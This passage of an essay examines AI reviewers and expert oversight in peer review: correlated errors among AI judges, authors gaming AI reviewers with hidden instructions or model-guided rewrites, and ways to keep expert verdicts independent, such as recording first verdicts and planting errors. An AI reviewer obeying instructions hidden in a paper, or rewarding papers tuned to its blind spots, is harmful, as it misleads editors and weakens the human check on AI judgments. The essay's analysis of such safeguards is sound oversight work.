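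If one model is as accurate as one human and humans' errors are independent, these results imply a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors, according to the formula for the effective number of judges. A panel of such models, whatever its size, would then be worth at most about three or four people. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independence and improved the scores.

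Authors can also write their papers to score better with AI reviewers. Some hide instructions in their papers that tell an AI to write a positive review. Conferences forbid this, but Baumann and colleagues found that a method the rules allow also works. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher with AI reviewers on average, although the research had not changed. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing, but it took only a single rewrite to achieve.

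King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official AI review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with their paper. In the process Turner describes, authors would revise against the prompt before submitting, and the editor would then read another AI review generated from a private prompt. This would fix many mistakes before anyone else read the paper. But every submission would also be optimised against the same AI reviewer, and a private prompt offers limited protection if the same model, with the same blind spots, is used for both reviews.

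### Keeping the expert's judgment independent

When an expert and an AI reach the same verdict separately, each makes the other more credible. That is no longer true if the expert has seen the AI's answer. Suppose an expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%, with independent errors, and that the expert sometimes just copies the AI:

| How often the expert copies the AI | They agree | The shared answer is right |
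|---|---|---|
| Never | 62% | 90% |
| Half the time | 81% | 84% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

The more the expert copies the AI, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the AI is right. If she always copies it, her approval adds no evidence at all. Her accuracy has still risen from 70% to 80%, so AI help can make her verdicts more accurate overall and also remove their value as a check on the AI.

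Experts who use the same assistant can also agree with one another because it influenced them all, even if it was wrong. In *EduPanel*, agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI made the experts more consistent, which it may have. But the rise is not evidence of accuracy, because showing 12 people the same wrong score could also bring their scores closer together.

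The simplest protection is to have experts record a verdict before they see the AI's, as in *EduPanel*, and to keep both their first and revised verdicts. Only the first is independent of the AI's, although the revised one may be more accurate. An organisation can also occasionally plant errors in the AI's output to measure how many its experts still catch. The first verdict matters even more when experts are judging work produced by an AI, because an AI critic built on the same model may miss the same flaws as the AI that produced the work.

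Another option is to have some experts judge without seeing the AI's opinion. Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI systems, used three AI reviewers to score 253 submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the 79 highest-scoring papers went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews and accepted 48. This gave a separate check on the papers the AI had passed, but not on the 174 it had rejected. Sending the experts a random sample of those 174, without telling them which papers the AI had rejected, would have shown roughly how many good papers it had missed.
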